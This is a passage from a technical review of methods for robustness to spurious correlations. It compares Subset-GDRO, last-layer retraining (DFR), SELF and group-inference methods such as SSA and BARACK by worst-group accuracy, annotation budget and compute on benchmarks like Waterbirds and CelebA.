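The most direct use of the annotations is to discard everything else and run Group DRO on the annotated samples. Sohoni and colleagues call this Subset-GDRO and gave it the same samples as BARACK. The table shows its worst-group accuracy, with BARACK's lead in parentheses:

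| Annotations per group | U-MNIST | Waterbirds | CelebA | U-CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 66.9% (29.3) | 76.4% (6.6) | 56.9% (24.2) | 83.4% (7.0) |
| 16 | 77.4% (19.0) | 83.9% (3.0) | 75.5% (7.5) | 86.0% (4.5) |
| 32 | 85.4% (11.5) | 86.9% (2.7) | 76.6% (7.2) | 88.6% (5.9) |
| 64 | 89.6% (7.8) | – | 79.0% (5.3) | 91.7% (3.5) |

On CelebA, Subset-GDRO with 64 annotations per group did worse than BARACK with eight. On Waterbirds, Subset-GDRO needed only twice as many annotations to match BARACK, probably because the full training set has just 56 waterbirds on land, which leaves few unannotated ones for BARACK to find.

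The poor results come from a lack of examples, not from a shortcut. The annotated groups are equally large, so gender doesn't predict hair color among them. But a ResNet-50 has about 25 million parameters and can fit 32 photographs in many ways that fail on new faces. With eight annotations per group, average accuracy on CelebA was 74.2%, so the classifier made many mistakes outside the worst group too. The standard deviation of worst-group accuracy was 13.1 points.

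Even so, 32 images were enough for Subset-GDRO to beat ERM on the worst group, by 17 points on CelebA and 16 points on Waterbirds. On U-MNIST, where there is no shortcut to remove and no pretrained network to start from, it did worse than ERM at every budget.

More annotations help considerably. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) trains an ImageNet network on only a group-balanced part of the validation split, with 133 images per group on Waterbirds and 182 on CelebA. It reaches 89.3% on Waterbirds, which matches SSA with the whole split, and 84.4% on CelebA, which is still five points lower than SSA.

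### Retraining only the last layer

Deep feature reweighting (DFR), the method of Kirichenko and colleagues, takes the features from the full dataset and uses the annotations only to decide how to combine them:

1. Train a network with ERM on all the training data, without group labels.
2. Remove its last layer and run the annotated images through the rest. A ResNet-50 turns each image into a list of 2,048 features, $h(x)$.
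3. Keep every annotated sample from the smallest group and draw equally many at random from each other group, to form a balanced set $B$.
4. Fit a new last layer by logistic regression on $B$:

$$\min_{W, b}\ \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{(x,y) \in B} -\log \hat p_{W,b}(y \mid h(x)) + \lambda \lVert W \rVert_1$$

5. Repeat the last two steps with ten random draws, and average the resulting weights.

The penalty $\lVert W \rVert_1$, the sum of the absolute weights, pushes most weights to zero. The penalty matters because the balanced Waterbirds set has only about 530 images for 2,048 features. Without it, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 92.9% to 87.7%.

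To see why a new last layer can be enough, suppose a network computes one feature for the bird and one for the background, each $+1$ for "water" and $-1$ for "land". If ERM gives the bird a weight of 1 and the background a weight of 2, a waterbird on land scores $1 - 2 = -1$, and the network predicts "landbird". In a balanced set the background doesn't predict the class, so logistic regression moves the background's weight toward zero and the score becomes positive.

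Real networks do seem to learn the bird's features. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on Waterbirds with ERM, and its worst-group accuracy was 73.8%. When they replaced the test backgrounds with plain gray, it reached 93.7%. The same change raised the accuracy of a network trained without minority images from 38.4% to 94%.

DFR and SSA can be compared at an equal budget, since both used the whole validation split for training and tuning. These are their worst-group accuracies:

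| Dataset | ERM | DFR | SSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9 ± 0.2% | 89.0 ± 0.6% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3 ± 1.1% | 89.8 ± 1.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7 ± 0.7% | 76.6 ± 0.7% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1 ± 0.8% | 69.9 ± 2.0% |

Neither method is better overall. DFR leads on Waterbirds partly because its last layer trains on the 133 waterbirds on land in the validation split, while SSA's classifier trains only on the 56 in the training set. LaBonte and colleagues found that adding half of the validation split to ordinary ERM training raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 72.4% to 81.6%. On CelebA, where the validation split has the same imbalance as the training data, the increase was 0.4 points.

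### What the group labels contribute

LaBonte and colleagues also retrained the last layer with only the classes balanced, which requires no group annotations. All four rows below use the training set and half of the validation split:

| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 81.6% | 44.5% | 69.1% | 59.1% |
| ERM, balanced classes | 81.9% | 67.2% | 69.2% | 61.4% |
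| Last layer, balanced classes | 92.6% | 73.7% | 64.7% | 80.4% |
| Last layer, balanced groups (DFR) | 92.4% | 87.0% | 70.8% | 81.8% |

(The CivilComments figures are higher than in the previous table because LaBonte and colleagues evaluate on four groups instead of 16.)

On Waterbirds and CivilComments, group labels add almost nothing to last-layer retraining. On CelebA they add 13 points, but class balancing alone accounts for more than two thirds of DFR's gain over ERM. Group DRO also shifts weight toward the blond class, so part of the large gain over ERM that SSA and BARACK achieve on CelebA is probably available without gender labels. Neither Nam's nor Sohoni's comparison includes a class-balanced baseline to test this.

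A variant of last-layer retraining goes back to using group annotations only for tuning. Selective last-layer finetuning (SELF) compares the ERM network with a copy saved earlier in training, selects the 20 to 500 held-out samples on which their predictions differ most, and adjusts the last layer on those samples. LaBonte and colleagues show in a simplified linear model why this should find minority samples. If the two networks differ by $\Delta$ in how they divide weight between the real feature $\phi_c$ and the spurious one $\phi_s$, their outputs for a sample of the positive class differ by

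$$|\Delta| \cdot |\phi_c - \phi_s|$$

With $\phi_c = 2$, the difference is $|\Delta|$ for a majority sample with $\phi_s = 1$ and $3|\Delta|$ for a minority sample with $\phi_s = -1$.

SELF reached 83.9% on CelebA, higher than any of the JTT results above. However, adjusting the last layer on randomly selected samples reached 80.2%, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points, so there is only weak evidence that the selection itself helps.

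### Results at equal annotation budgets

For CelebA, the number of annotated blond men is the most useful common measure. The table counts those used for training and for tuning, and gives worst-group accuracy:

| Annotated blond men | Tuning only (JTT) | Annotated samples only | Last layer | Inferred groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 8 | 82.2% | – | – | 86.7% (SSA) |
| 16 | – | 56.9% | – | 81.1% (BARACK) |
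| About 18 | 81.1% | – | – | 90.0% (SSA) |
| 23 | – | – | 78.2% | – |
| 32 | – | 75.5% | – | 83.0% (BARACK) |
| 46 | – | – | 83.7% | – |
| 64 | – | 76.6% | – | 83.8% (BARACK) |
| 69 | – | – | 87.0% | – |
| 128 | – | 79.0% | – | 84.3% (BARACK) |
| 182 | 81.1% | 84.4% | 88.3% | 89.8% (SSA) |

The last-layer results with 23 to 69 men come from an experiment in which LaBonte and colleagues replaced blond men with blond women without changing the size of the set. Accuracy was 62.8% with about five men and 72.0% with about 12. These figures probably understate what last-layer retraining can do, because the researchers balanced only the classes. With 23 men and 161 women, the men got about 6% of the total weight instead of the 25% they would get with balanced groups.

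With that caveat, inferring groups looks clearly better than last-layer retraining with fewer than about 20 annotated blond men. SSA reaches 86.7% with eight, far above what we would expect from the last-layer experiment at that number. Last-layer retraining matches BARACK by about 50 men and is within 1.5 points of SSA with 182.

A direct test at small budgets would give DFR and SSA the same eight or 18 men. Kirichenko and colleagues' comparison uses the whole validation split, so it doesn't test small budgets. LaBonte and colleagues reduced the group annotations to 1% of their usual number, which is six images for Waterbirds and 99 for CelebA. DFR lost more accuracy than SELF at the lowest budgets, as expected of a method that must fit a classifier to those images. Their comparison didn't include SSA or BARACK.

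DFR also requires more annotation than the figure of 182 men suggests. To find them, an annotator has to check all 3,056 blond photographs in the validation split. DFR needs non-blond people as well. On CelebA, one draw gave about 85% and the average of three gave 88.6%. Three separate draws require about 1,100 more photographs, all of non-blond people, for a total of about 4,200. SSA reached 90.0% with about 2,000 annotations.

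ProME and POTER, which also use the annotations directly, do about as well as SSA or better with the whole validation split.

### Computing cost, label errors and features

The four uses differ in more than accuracy:

| Use of the annotations | Training required | Source of wrong group labels | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning only (JTT) | Two networks, repeated for different settings | None in training | Relearned from all the data |
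| Annotated samples only | One short run | Annotators | Relearned from the annotated samples |
| Last layer (DFR) | One ERM network, then logistic regression | Annotators | Kept from ERM |
| Inferred groups (SSA, BARACK) | Group predictor, then Group DRO | Annotators and predictor | Relearned from all the data |

Last-layer retraining takes by far the least compute for a developer who already has an ERM network. Kirichenko and colleagues refitted the last layer on 1.2 million images in minutes on one GPU, after computing the features once. SSA took 18 hours on CelebA. DFR also works with a poor starting network. With one choice of settings, ERM reached only 24.1% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, and DFR raised it to 88.0%.

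Wrong group labels can't affect JTT's training, but wrong class labels are a problem. A photograph of a blond man labeled "not blond" may well end up in the error set because the first network correctly classifies it as blond. The second network then trains on the wrong label $\lambda$ times.

DFR and Subset-GDRO avoid the group predictor's errors, but annotation errors affect them directly. In experiments by Stromberg and colleagues, last-layer refitting did about seven points worse on CelebA when 20% of the gender labels were wrong. A group predictor may average out such errors if they are random.

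Annotated samples used to retrain the last layer must also be new to the network. When Kirichenko and colleagues took the balanced set from the ERM training data, accuracy on CelebA was 80.7% instead of 88.3%. The network had already fitted the blond men in that set, so their features no longer resembled those of blond men in the test set. Removing all blond men from the ERM training data and using them only for the last layer raised accuracy to 89.0%. A developer whose annotations come from the training set, as in BARACK, should therefore train a new network without those samples before trying DFR.

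The most important difference between DFR and the methods that train a new classifier is whether the features need to change. On the standard benchmarks, they don't. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained more of the network from scratch on the balanced annotated set, accuracy on CelebA fell from 88.3% for the last layer to 83.0% for the last block of layers and 77.8% for the whole network. The result gets worse as the annotated samples have to determine more parameters, which is also the problem with Subset-GDRO.

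But DFR can only reweight what ERM has learned. On Waterbirds without ImageNet pretraining, it reached just 53.9%, because 4,795 images are too few to learn good features from scratch. A very strong shortcut limits it too. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a small network to recognize digits whose color matched the class in 80% to 100% of cases. These are the worst-group accuracies:

| Color matches the class | ERM | DFR |
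|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 99.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 77.3% |

A network trained without the correlation reached 94.5% accuracy. When the correlation is 95%, DFR recovers nearly all of the lost accuracy, but at 99.5% it remains 14 points short. At that level, the few digits with the wrong color might be more useful for relearning the features with Group DRO, if a group predictor can find them. When the correlation is 100%, the training set has no such digits, so inferring groups can't help and the developer has to rely on annotated samples from elsewhere.
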